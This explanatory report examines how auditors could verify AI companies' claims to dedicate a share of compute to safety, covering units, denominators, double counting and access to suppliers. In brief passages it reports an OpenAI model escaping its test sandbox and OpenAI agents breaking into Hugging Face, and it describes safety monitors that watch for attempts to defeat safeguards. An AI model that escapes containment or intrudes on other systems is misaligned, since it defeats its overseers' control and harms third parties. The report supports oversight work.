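# Verifying computing capacity dedicated to AI safety: tracing it to physical machines and counting it once

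## What companies promise and why the promises need checking

Verifying safety compute means checking whether an AI company gives AI safety work the computing capacity it says it does. Compute is the computing capacity used to build and run AI systems. Safety work includes research on keeping AI systems under human control, tests for dangerous abilities, and monitoring of systems while they run, though companies define its limits differently. A company makes a dedication claim when it states that some amount or share of its compute is for this work.

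Since 2023, AI companies have voluntarily claimed to dedicate computing capacity to safety, mostly with only their own word as evidence. In 2026, some researchers proposed that American law require a minimum share. Whether the commitments are voluntary or required, someone has to be able to check them. Computing capacity is easier to check than most of what companies promise about AI because it consists of physical machines that someone built, sold and pays a very large electricity bill to run.

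### Chips, clusters and landlords

The most important machines are accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). A manufacturer mounts several accelerators, commonly eight, in a server, which also holds ordinary processors, memory and network ports. Many servers joined by a fast network form a cluster, which can work on a single job.

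Training a leading model, which means running the long calculation that sets its internal numbers, can tie up tens of thousands of accelerators for months. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, can be split into small pieces that run in many places at once. Safety experiments range from retraining a large model to work that needs one server for an afternoon. They also don't need separate machines, because a scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to free machines, can give the same accelerator to a safety team in the morning and a product team in the afternoon.

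An AI company rarely owns all the accelerators it uses or keeps them all in one place. A large data centre takes years to plan and build, and the electricity connection can take even longer, so a company that wants capacity this year has to rent it. The big cloud companies (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) rent out accelerators by the hour or by the year, and all three have invested in AI companies that then became their customers. Smaller firms, such as CoreWeave, also buy accelerators and rent them out, and may themselves rent space in another company's building. Here, "supplier" means any firm that provides capacity to another, from the chip maker to the cloud company.

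Under this arrangement, four or five firms may hold records of the same accelerator. That gives an auditor plenty to compare, but each firm may also be able to claim credit for the accelerator.

Announcements tend to blur three quantities: contracted capacity, which a supplier has promised; installed capacity, which is present and working; and used capacity, which actually ran jobs. It can take years to get from a contract to a working cluster, and even a busy cluster has idle hours, repairs and failed jobs. The natural unit for measuring capacity is the accelerator-hour, which is one accelerator for one hour, and it's always worth checking whether a figure means hours available or hours in use.

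The running example is an invented company, Example Lab, which declares 100,000 accelerators and claims that 20,000 of them (20%) are dedicated to safety. Over a year of 8,760 hours, those 20,000 accelerators offer about 175 million accelerator-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that capacity is worth about $350 million a year, and the company could instead sell it to customers or use it for its next model. At any realistic rent, keeping such a claim is expensive, even though making it costs almost nothing.

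### The promises so far

OpenAI made the best-known promise to dedicate compute to AI safety. In July 2023 it announced a new team, Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could steer AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to this work. The promise was fairly precise because it included both a percentage and the total it applied to, which most later promises did not.

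In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team, which had lasted less than a year. Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times struggled to get compute. The journalist Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it anything close to the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs.

In August 2024, after Leike had claimed that OpenAI had not kept its commitment, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20% of the company's computing resources for safety measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The wording had changed from compute secured by a date in 2023 to the company's computing resources, and from one team's problem to safety measures in general.

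Leike knew what his team received, while Altman could find out what the whole company spent. Their statements might both be true if safety work outside Leike's team made up the difference. Without allocation records, an outsider could not tell whose statement was accurate, and the argument went little further.

Compute returned to safety announcements in the summer of 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it during tests. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused efforts to train frontier models, the most capable of the day, and shifted resources towards safety. In its own post, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI gave more detail about the pause than about the shift. It wrote that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training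 by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned frontier run was still on hold on the day of the post.

When a company pauses training, the freed accelerators can serve paying customers, run safety experiments, generate data for the next training run, or stand idle. Evidence that a company paused training is therefore weak evidence that it moved compute to safety.

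In the same week, OpenAI put the extra load from its new safety monitoring at about 20% of compute, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This is the compute used to monitor models as they work. It is unrelated to the 20% figure from 2023, though the two could easily appear together in a press release.

According to press reports in September, Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, gave another figure, saying that 5 to 10% of compute had moved to safety. As reported, this is the amount moved, not safety's total share. Calculating that share would require knowing how much compute safety work had before the move, and whether the percentage refers to the whole company's compute or only the research division's.

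Anthropic has been vaguer about quantities than OpenAI. In September its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them. "Efforts" could mean staff, money or machines, so no auditor could show the claim to be false, though it may well be true.

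Both companies made larger announcements around 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. They described an earlier pause in the company's training as a competitive sacrifice and said that OpenAI did not know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. The statement gives no figure for the share of compute dedicated to safety. Still, the complaint about rivals is probably the best self-interested argument a company can make for verification, because a lab that gives up capacity would want to know that its competitors are giving some up too.

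Anthropic's announcement included more countable details. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and that Amodei said it would wait longer if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were to follow. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI for research on future models.

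These measures are expressed in weeks and numbers of people. A hundred engineers who change projects will presumably take some compute with them, but we don't know whether that is half a percent of the company's capacity or ten percent. One item does concern machines directly. Mathur describes highly restricted clusters in which Anthropic will train and run its most sensitive models to make them harder to steal. A company could plausibly list such clusters as safety compute because they exist for security reasons, even though they are used for frontier training.

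Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, who come from independent organisations and have access like an employee's. He wants legislation to require them everywhere. These evaluators could in principle check how the company allocates its accelerators, but it is less clear whether they can in practice. The commentator thezvi welcomes the commitment in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but thinks the laboratories are not delivering the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to hide.

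### Shares required by law

So far, a company that missed its target has risked embarrassment, but proposals made in 2026 would make the consequences more serious. In July, employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for "pacing" automated AI development, which means controlling how fast AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts more than 1,300 signatures. The letter did not specify a policy, but others soon tried to.

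The most concrete proposal on compute is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. The group calls its ideas tentative and says it put them together in less than a week. Its central scheme would require a frontier company to spend at least 70% of its compute on inference for outside customers. The company would also have to spend a minimum share on safety research or donate that share to outside safety nonprofits. This minimum would begin at around 5% and could later rise to 25%.

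The customer floor is mainly meant to take compute away from the development of new models while leaving the company a way to earn money with it. The safety floor then directs part of the remaining compute to safety research that might otherwise lose the internal competition for machines. Some of that research needs a lot of compute, either for large experiments in advance or for better monitoring at run time. As a precaution, AI Futures Project wants the safety floor to start low enough that little harm would follow if a company in effect spent all of it on making its models more capable. Regulators would raise it only once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety progress without too much progress in capabilities.

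To enforce the floors, the group wants third-party or government auditors inside the companies, with the same access as privileged employees. It thinks whistleblower interviews and protections might suffice if penalties were harsh enough, but it prefers auditors. A company could meet the 70% floor by serving a friendly outside firm that uses the company's models to generate training data and sells the data back. Under the proposal, companies would therefore agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, and the auditors would also check compliance with both commitments.

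Such a regime would depend heavily on accurate measurement, because with both floors at their maximum, only 5% of compute is left for developing more capable models. For the invented Example Lab, that means 70,000 accelerators for customers, 25,000 for safety and 5,000 for development. If the company passed off just 1,000 development accelerators as safety machines, 1% of its total, its development capacity would grow by a fifth. Passing off 5,000 would double it. AI Futures Project makes a similar allowance in its own modelling. It assumes that legitimate safety research will yield capability gains worth another 5% of compute, so the two floors together act like a single 90% floor for outside customers. An audit with an error of five percentage points in either direction would be roughly good enough for judging a voluntary 20% pledge. Under these floors, the same error would be as large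 as the entire share the law leaves for development, so the audit could miss a doubling of that share.

The group doubts that fixed compute shares are the best instrument. They gain time mostly early on, at lower capability levels, while the group would rather gain it later, when the systems are more dangerous and also more useful for safety research. In principle it prefers limits on the risk each company runs, as estimated by independent assessors. But compute shares are quantities that can be checked, and they apply equally to all frontier companies, which makes it harder for a government to use them against a company it dislikes.

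IFP is more cautious and sets no percentage. Under its proposal, the government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds through careful analysis. Incentives would move compute and talent away from the risky activity only if a company crossed a threshold. Those resources could go to wider use of existing AI, through inference and new applications, or to research that makes further automation safer, including research on society's defences.

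IFP holds back partly because the evidence is unsettled. It accepts that companies are automating more and more of their research, but finds much less agreement on whether this speeds up progress overall. Anthropic's own tests suggested a new, steeper trend, while independent measurements by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP notes that even full automation might only keep the present trend going. A slowdown could also delay the benefits of more capable AI, which might include new medicines and faster growth. IFP wants early measures to impose little burden if the danger turns out to be small, to avoid putting careful companies at a disadvantage, and to leave behind no regulator that somebody could later misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few firms.

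IFP thinks that a government caught unprepared might respond crudely, such as by banning new data centres. It therefore recommends preparing now, and much of that preparation is for verification: shared hardware for testing methods, prize competitions, and one data centre built so that outsiders can verify it completely.

The disagreement between the two groups matters less for an auditor than one might expect, because both plans need somebody who can determine which machines a company has and what they are doing. A fixed floor requires continuous proof that the company is meeting the promised share. A conditional plan requires a reliable record of where the compute was before the threshold, followed by proof that it moved. The auditor must also know in advance which capacity could move and how quickly, since a company that has committed its accelerators to customers on three-year contracts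 can't reassign them to a safety team at short notice.

### Four questions

When a company claims to dedicate a share of its computing capacity to safety, that share is the accelerator-hours for safety work divided by all the accelerator-hours the company had in the same period. An auditor needs answers to four questions to check the claim.

An existence test checks whether the claimed machines exist by tracing the claim to physical hardware. The 20,000 safety accelerators claimed by Example Lab, an invented company, might be running in a Texas data center, or they might be on order for delivery next year. The usual worry is that a company inflates its safety share by counting capacity it has only contracted for. A customer floor creates a second incentive to overcount, because nonexistent machines listed as serving customers would make the real development work look like a smaller share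 of the total.

Double counting means crediting the same accelerator for the same hours to more than one claim, claimant or purpose. A cloud company may report that it provides capacity for safety research while its tenant reports the same machines as its own contribution. Double counting can also happen within one company, without bad faith. Monitoring that runs alongside customers' conversations could plausibly count as either a safety measure or part of serving customers, and a company that must meet minimum shares of 70% and 25% for the two purposes would have an incentive to count it under both.

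A company can raise its reported safety share by leaving machines used for other work out of its declared total. Suppose Example Lab, an invented company, declares 100,000 accelerators, of which 20,000 are dedicated to safety. Its reported share is 20%, but if it really has 125,000 accelerators, the true share is 16%. Inspecting the declared machines would not reveal the omission. To test whether the total is complete, inspectors have to start with evidence from outside the declaration, such as a supplier's sales or a site's power consumption, and look for machines the company left out.

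**Do the machines do safety work?** A company can count real machines once, in a complete total, and still use them to train its next product. AI Futures Project expects a regulator to find it very hard to separate safety research from capabilities research, because the company knows far more about its research than the regulator does and because most research will probably mix the two. The group would therefore have companies publish what they do with the computing capacity set aside for safety. An inventory can establish that the invented Example Lab's 20,000 accelerators are where the company says they are, but an auditor has to look at the jobs running on them to learn what they are being used for.

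## Turning a promise into a figure that can be checked

A company that promises 20% of its compute to safety could mean any of several quantities, and the largest can be forty times the smallest. An auditor can start work only once the company has settled both halves of the fraction behind the promise:

safety share = safety accelerator-hours ÷ all accelerator-hours

The numerator and denominator must cover the same period and the same corporate boundary, meaning the list of companies and contracts whose machines count. If a company has 1,000 accelerators for 100 hours and gives 200 of them to safety work throughout, the share is 20,000 accelerator-hours out of 100,000, or 20%. If it moves those 200 to other work halfway through, the share is 10%, although the company could truthfully have announced 20% on the first day.

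No common standard exists for filling in the two halves. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, contrasts this with financial accounting. Shared accounting principles let a company with accounts at several banks produce one set of books that outsiders can compare with another company's. CSET thinks the lack of a similar standard for compute makes it hard to audit how companies use their machines.

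Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose seven principles for such a standard in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, which deals with counting the money and compute behind an AI model. They focus on laws that impose duties once a model crosses a threshold of cost or compute, where unclear counting rules would give companies loopholes. They want rules that are hard to game, don't discourage companies from reducing risks, and work the same way across companies and countries. A safety share differs from the cost of training a model, but some of the principles still apply, as noted below.

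### Capacity held and capacity used

A company can correctly report different safety shares depending on what it measures. Suppose it has 1,000 accelerators and reserves 200 for safety. The safety accelerators run jobs half the time, and the other 800 run jobs 80% of the time. The safety share is 20% of the capacity held but 13.5% of the capacity used (100 out of 740). If the company divides the safety capacity used by the capacity of the whole fleet, it gets 10% (100 out of 1,000).

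An advantage of counting held capacity is that outsiders can check much of it. They can examine contracts and deliveries and walk through the building to estimate how many accelerators a company has. Held capacity also reflects the income a company gives up, since a machine reserved for safety researchers can't earn money elsewhere while they fix their code. But a company could reserve a large block of machines for a team too small to use it.

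Used capacity is closer to what the public presumably cares about, but to measure it the auditor has to rely on the company's own job records. A target for used hours also gives a team an incentive to run pointless jobs.

Either method needs a rule for idle machines. Johnson's *Building the Foundation for Unit Economics at an AI Infrastructure Company* describes a way of splitting cloud costs that would suit this purpose. It separates capacity that is running a task, spare capacity reserved alongside that task on the same machine, and whole machines kept ready with no task. A company that reported its accelerators this way would show whether its safety allocation was busy, partly busy or in reserve. The most useful headline figure is probably held capacity, with idle machines counted in both the numerator and the denominator, as long as the company also publishes used hours so that anyone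 can see a wide gap between the two.

### Whose machines count

Ownership is a poor test of which machines belong in the total, because AI companies rent much of what they use. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) lists Microsoft, AWS, CoreWeave and Oracle among the companies behind OpenAI's compute. If OpenAI counted only machines it owned, the fraction might leave out most of its operations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separately estimates how much compute AI developers use and how much they own.

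Subsidiaries create the opposite problem. If the company with 1,000 accelerators moves 250 development accelerators to a sister company and keeps its 200 safety accelerators, its safety share rises from 20% to 26.7% without any additional safety work. One principle from Casper and colleagues helps because it allows a "developer" to span several legal entities. Applied to a safety share, the principle would put every company under common control inside the boundary, along with all the capacity those companies rent.

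Partners' computing capacity is harder to count. A cloud company may run a lab's models on its own machines for its own customers, and the lab may have no say over those machines. It seems reasonable to leave them out, provided the lab leaves them out of both its safety figure and its total. If a lab claims credit for a partner's safety research, it also has to add the rest of the capacity covered by that partnership to its total. Otherwise it could count its partners' safety hours but not their other work.

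### Twenty per cent of which total?

OpenAI's pledge shows how much a percentage promise depends on its denominator. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised 20% of "the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Two weeks later, Leike told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that "secured" covered everything OpenAI had access to at that moment and everything it had placed purchase orders for. The total was therefore a fixed amount, part installed and part contracted.

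Even someone who knew that amount could not have worked out how much the team was due each year. A source in Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

The table below applies some of these readings to a hypothetical company. The company has 10,000 accelerators on the day of its promise and none on order, and its fleet triples every year. An accelerator-year is one accelerator for one year.

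| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total accelerator-years | Share of all capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 10,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 270,000 | 400,000 | 100% |
| 20% of the current fleet | 2,000 | 6,000 | 18,000 | 54,000 | 80,000 | 20% |
| 20% of the original fleet, each year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2% |
| 5% of the original fleet, each year | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

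The company could describe any of the last three rows as "20% of our compute" and find some wording to defend it.

Tripling each year is realistic. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, puts the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, and explains why revenue grew just as fast. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 figure. The real pledge covered more than that because it included purchase orders, but how much more isn't public. If orders had brought the illustrative company's secured total to 30,000 accelerators, 20% of it would be 6,000. That is more than half of the machines it had in the first year, but only about 2% of those it had in the fourth.

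A listener had raised the same worry with Wiblin in 2023, asking whether a share of the compute secured so far would look small as the company grew. Leike thought the pledge should instead be compared with what OpenAI had previously invested in alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), and said it was far more than a threefold increase. He was also confident that his team could get more compute if it had a good plan for using it.

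With a fixed total, the company knows exactly what it is giving up, researchers can plan around a known quantity, and the auditor has to establish the base only once. But a fixed total doesn't show whether safety work is keeping up with the rest of the company. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so fixed promises across the industry are probably shrinking quickly as a share of companies' computing power. A legal minimum share needs a total that is recalculated every period.

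The date had dropped out of public discussion even before Altman restated the pledge in August 2024. Members of the US Senate (2024) had already written to OpenAI about a commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources". A reader who saw only their letter and Altman's post, which NDTV (2024) reproduced, would reasonably have expected something like the second row of the table.

The length of the measurement period matters too. If the auditor counts machines on a single day, the company can lend them to the safety team for that day. With a four-year average, the company can fall short for three years and say that it will provide most of the capacity in the fourth. Three months seems a good compromise, and it may match the company's own books. According to Kahn, OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. An auditor could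 therefore compare the promise with each quarter's budget and then with any additions.

### Choosing a unit

If all of a company's accelerators are the same, nearly every unit of measurement gives the same share for safety. But real fleets are mixed. OpenAI, for example, now has its own inference chip, Jalapeño, alongside accelerators from partners. If a company gives safety researchers its oldest machines, the share it dedicates to safety will look larger in some units than in others.

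In an illustrative fleet of 10,000 accelerators, the safety team has 2,000 A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020, and everyone else has 8,000 H100s, the next generation. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) supplies most of the figures needed to convert these counts into other measures. It treats 50 A100s as equal to 15.76 H100s and prices an A100 at $7,000 and an H100 at $25,000. Both chips in its comparison have 80 gigabytes of memory. For electricity, the table uses the H100's rating of 700 watts and an assumed 400 watts for the A100.

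| Unit | Safety machines | Whole fleet | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
| Memory | 160,000 GB | 800,000 GB | 20% |
| Megawatts | 0.8 | 6.4 | 12.5% |
| H100-equivalents | 630 | 8,630 | 7.3% |
| Purchase price | $14 million | $214 million | 6.5% |

The same machines make up 20% of the fleet by count but 7.3% by computing power. If the company instead gave safety 2,000 H100s and the rest of the fleet were A100s, safety's share would be about 44% in H100-equivalents.

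Accelerators are the easiest unit to count on site, and accelerator-hours also measure how long the company had them. Neither accounts for some chips being much faster than others. Peak operations per second, which chip makers publish, does account for speed, but the figure depends on the type of data assumed. Nvidia's headline figure for the H100, 1,979 trillion operations per second, assumes "sparse" data, in which half of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip some of the arithmetic. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) halves the figure to 989 for ordinary "dense" data and requires the same convention for every chip in a comparison. A company that used sparse figures for its safety machines and dense figures for the rest would double the reported capacity of its safety machines relative to the others.

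H100-equivalents make peak speed easier to picture by expressing it as a number of H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7 chip equals about 2.3 H100s. The unit is convenient for comparing companies, but it still measures what chips could do at their best.

Memory often limits how much work chips do. To produce each piece of an answer, a chip has to read a large part of the model from memory, and its arithmetic units may spend much of that time waiting. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) argues that this kind of work depends on how many bytes a chip can hold and how fast it can read them. Between Nvidia's A100 and its later B200, peak calculating speed rose about sevenfold while memory bandwidth rose about fourfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for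 Large Language Models* (2026). The 7.3% figure might therefore understate how useful 2,000 A100s are to a safety team that mostly runs existing models to study their behaviour. For a team that wants to train large models, the figure would be about right or too high.

Megawatts are useful because an electricity company measures them. But newer chips do more work per watt, and a site's consumption includes cooling and networking as well as accelerators. Dollars can cover any mixture of hardware and show what a promise costs, but they also depend on the terms of the deal. If a supplier that has invested in the AI company discounts the machines used for products, the safety share of spending rises even though no machines have been reassigned.

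For a mixed fleet, H100-equivalent hours are probably the least bad headline unit. More important, the company should declare how many accelerators of each model it held and for how many hours, so that anyone who prefers another unit can redo the calculation.

### Which work counts as safety

In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI gave the compute a fairly narrow purpose, which was aligning systems much smarter than people. It described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional, and said that many teams would contribute. Leike told Wiblin that another team might scale up his team's methods and use much of the compute in doing so. Counting only the Superalignment team's machines could therefore give too low a figure. Counting by purpose avoids this problem but requires someone to judge the purpose.

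That judgement is difficult even for honest researchers. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike divided the tasks of alignment research into two groups. The first is running machine-learning experiments and reading the results, which looks much like the work of making AI more capable. The second is answering questions particular to alignment, such as which experiments would help people supervise a system they can't fully understand.

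Casper and colleagues suggest letting a developer leave compute out of its count if the developer used it only to reduce risks to society, so that being careful doesn't bring a company closer to a legal threshold. This gives the developer a reason to label as much work as possible as safety, and a company that has promised a share of its compute to safety has the same incentive. The strict requirement that the compute be used only to reduce risks guards against this.

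An experiment on whether a model is lying would probably pass the test. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between its answers, would probably fail. Leike described it to Wiblin as the main way of aligning current models, but it also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use and easier to sell. Even the Superalignment project's main goal, to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, might fail. Leike and Filan discussed whether such a system could also be used to make AI more capable, which Leike thought would be more complicated in practice than it sounds.

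It would be odd if a promise to fund alignment research excluded the project it was announced for, but a looser test lets a company count almost any product improvement towards the promise. Itemised reports, which Casper and colleagues call for in another of their principles, would avoid having to choose between the two tests. A company could list work that passes the strict test on one line and work with mixed purposes on another, and readers could decide how much of the second to accept. OpenAI's announcement of its pledge gave neither a breakdown by activity nor a test for borderline work, and Kahn's source says the people doing the work had no clear metric either.

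Monitoring is the most important borderline case because it can use so much compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, with large differences between workloads. Press accounts in August 2026 often shortened this to 20% of compute. At that rate, 100 accelerators doing monitored work need about 20 more to monitor them, so even a company that monitored everything would use about 17% of its compute (20 of 120 accelerators) for monitoring.

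OpenAI requires this monitoring only for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as the company's Sol, and for all inference with tools by Astra, a more capable model. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI has not said what share of its compute this work uses. If 300 of a fleet's 1,000 accelerators did monitored work, a 20% overhead would take about 60 accelerators, or 6% of the fleet. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* correctly reports the overhead as relative to the monitored work, but its next sentence describes it as a fifth of a computing cluster.

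This can reasonably be called safety work. The system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, and OpenAI could save a lot of compute by switching it off. A spokesperson also said that the cost reflects internal research and that customers won't pay for it.

The case against counting monitoring as safety compute is that OpenAI now treats it as a condition of running these models at all. Monitoring also grows with the activity being monitored, so a company that doubled its riskiest training would roughly double its monitoring, and could then report more safety compute without having done any more research. This seems a good reason to report monitoring separately from safety research. Monitoring doesn't fit well under the 2023 pledge, which was about solving a research problem, but Altman's later phrase about safety efforts across the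 company would easily cover it.

The denominator needs much less judgement, because it includes every accelerator-hour. People who count the compute behind a single model have to decide what to include. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind note that the usual sums leave out the compute spent on training reward models, which score another model's answers, and sometimes the compute spent on generating training data. For Microsoft's phi-4 model, generating data took about a quarter of the pre-training budget. Anthony Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, would count all the computation that could have influenced a model but leave out discarded trial models. Casper and colleagues disagree with him about the discarded models. This disagreement doesn't affect a company-wide share, because a failed run occupies the machines just as a successful one does, and its hours go into the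 total.

### Example Lab's claim in full

Example Lab, the invented company in the running example, can now state its claim in a form that an auditor could test. Its fleet is larger from here on. It claims that for a 90-day quarter it dedicated 40,000 of its 200,000 identical accelerators, or 20%, to safety. It owns some of the accelerators and rents the others from two invented suppliers, a cloud company called P and a company called N whose business is renting out accelerators.

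| Source | All accelerators | Claimed for safety | Share of that source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned | 80,000 | 15,000 | 18.75% |
| Rented from P | 70,000 | 15,000 | 21.4% |
| Rented from N | 50,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
| Total | 200,000 | 40,000 | 20% |

The invented lab claims to have held 432 million accelerator-hours of capacity over the 90-day quarter (200,000 accelerators for 2,160 hours), with 86.4 million of them for safety. Both figures include idle machines, and the lab claims that all 200,000 accelerators were installed and available throughout the quarter. The figures cover every company the lab controls and everything it rents. The total applies only to this quarter and will be calculated again for the next. Because the accelerators are identical, converting them to H100-equivalents would leave the safety share at 20%. For now, safety work means whatever the lab has labelled as such.

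An error in the numerator changes the share more than an equal error in the denominator. If 1,000 of the accelerators claimed for safety turn out to be doing other work, the hypothetical lab's share falls from 20% to 19.5%. If the auditor instead finds 1,000 undeclared accelerators that do no safety work, the share falls only to 19.9%. The lab would have to hide about 5,100 machines to inflate its share as much as it would by mislabelling 1,000.

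## Who can audit, and what they must be allowed to see

The invented Example Lab's claim is now specific enough to test, but an auditor can't test it from the lab's summary alone. The auditor also needs the lab's internal records, its suppliers' records and entry to the buildings. The voluntary arrangements that AI companies entered in late 2026 provide some access to internal records, but little to suppliers' records or buildings.

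### The records inside the company

Three sets of company records matter most. Contracts with suppliers show how much capacity the company has bought or rented, and for which dates. The asset register, the company's list of its equipment, should give each accelerator's serial number and location so that the auditor knows which machines to look for. Job records from the schedulers show which team used which accelerators and when.

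The auditor, rather than the company, also has to choose what to examine, because a company could prepare an honest-looking spreadsheet of compute by team that leaves out the weeks when it lent the safety machines to someone else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends safeguards against this, including random sampling of logs, interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers. Interviews matter for compute because job labels are often cryptic, and sometimes only the engineer who wrote a label knows what it covers.

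Auditing takes time. Three outside researchers investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and they had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's. Auditors would probably have the same problem with a quarter's job records for 200,000 accelerators.

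### Getting past the company to its suppliers

The fictional Example Lab rents 120,000 of its 200,000 accelerators, including 25,000 of the 40,000 it claims for safety. An auditor whose rights bind only the lab can read the lab's copies of contracts and invoices, but can't demand asset registers from the cloud company P or the rental company N, or enter their buildings. Even the 80,000 accelerators that the lab owns may be in a building where the landlord controls access.

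A supplier that wants to help may not be free to do so, because its contract may forbid it to discuss a customer's equipment.

One remedy is an audit clause in the supply contract, which lets a named auditor, or any auditor of a stated kind, inspect the supplier's records and machines. In banking, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required similar clauses since January 2025. A bank's contract for technology that supports its critical functions must give inspection rights to the bank, its appointed auditor and its regulator. But a clause binds only the parties to the contract, so if N keeps its machines in another firm's building, N needs a similar clause in its own lease. Adding an audit clause to a contract already in force requires the supplier's agreement, and a supplier with other customers waiting has little reason to agree.

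Written consent is quicker. The supplier agrees to show specified records to the auditor, and the AI company releases the supplier from its duty of confidentiality. This suits a first audit, but the supplier can refuse the next one, perhaps because its records have become embarrassing.

A legal power to audit doesn't need anyone's agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a related scheme in which developers notify a government or international body before training a highly capable model, and compute suppliers verify the notification before providing the machines. This would involve suppliers in overseeing large training runs, but the share of compute dedicated to safety also depends on many smaller jobs. National powers are also limited abroad, and the board notes that developers could avoid some hardware checks by renting capacity in other jurisdictions.

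The auditor needs a default rule for suppliers that still refuse access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. For a safety share, the natural way to apply this is to keep the unverified machines in the total but leave them out of the safety figure. If N refused, the invented Example Lab's share would fall from 20% to 15% (30,000 of 200,000). If P refused as well, it would fall to 7.5%. This is hard on a lab whose supplier is merely unhelpful, but it gives the lab a good reason to insist on an audit clause the next time it rents. If P's contract has such a clause and N consents in writing for the quarter, the lab's claim stays at 20% until the auditor has looked at the records.

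### Access under the arrangements of late 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House accord on AI safety. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the accord's four commitments: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The external auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. None of the four commitments mentions compute. An auditor could perhaps argue that monitoring can't operate as intended without enough machines to run it, but that would justify examining little beyond the monitoring budget.

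Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is voluntary and neither establishes a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to set standards, so they could still add compute records, but outsiders have no obvious way to make them do so. The White House did not answer directly when the Associated Press asked how the administration would monitor the companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*.

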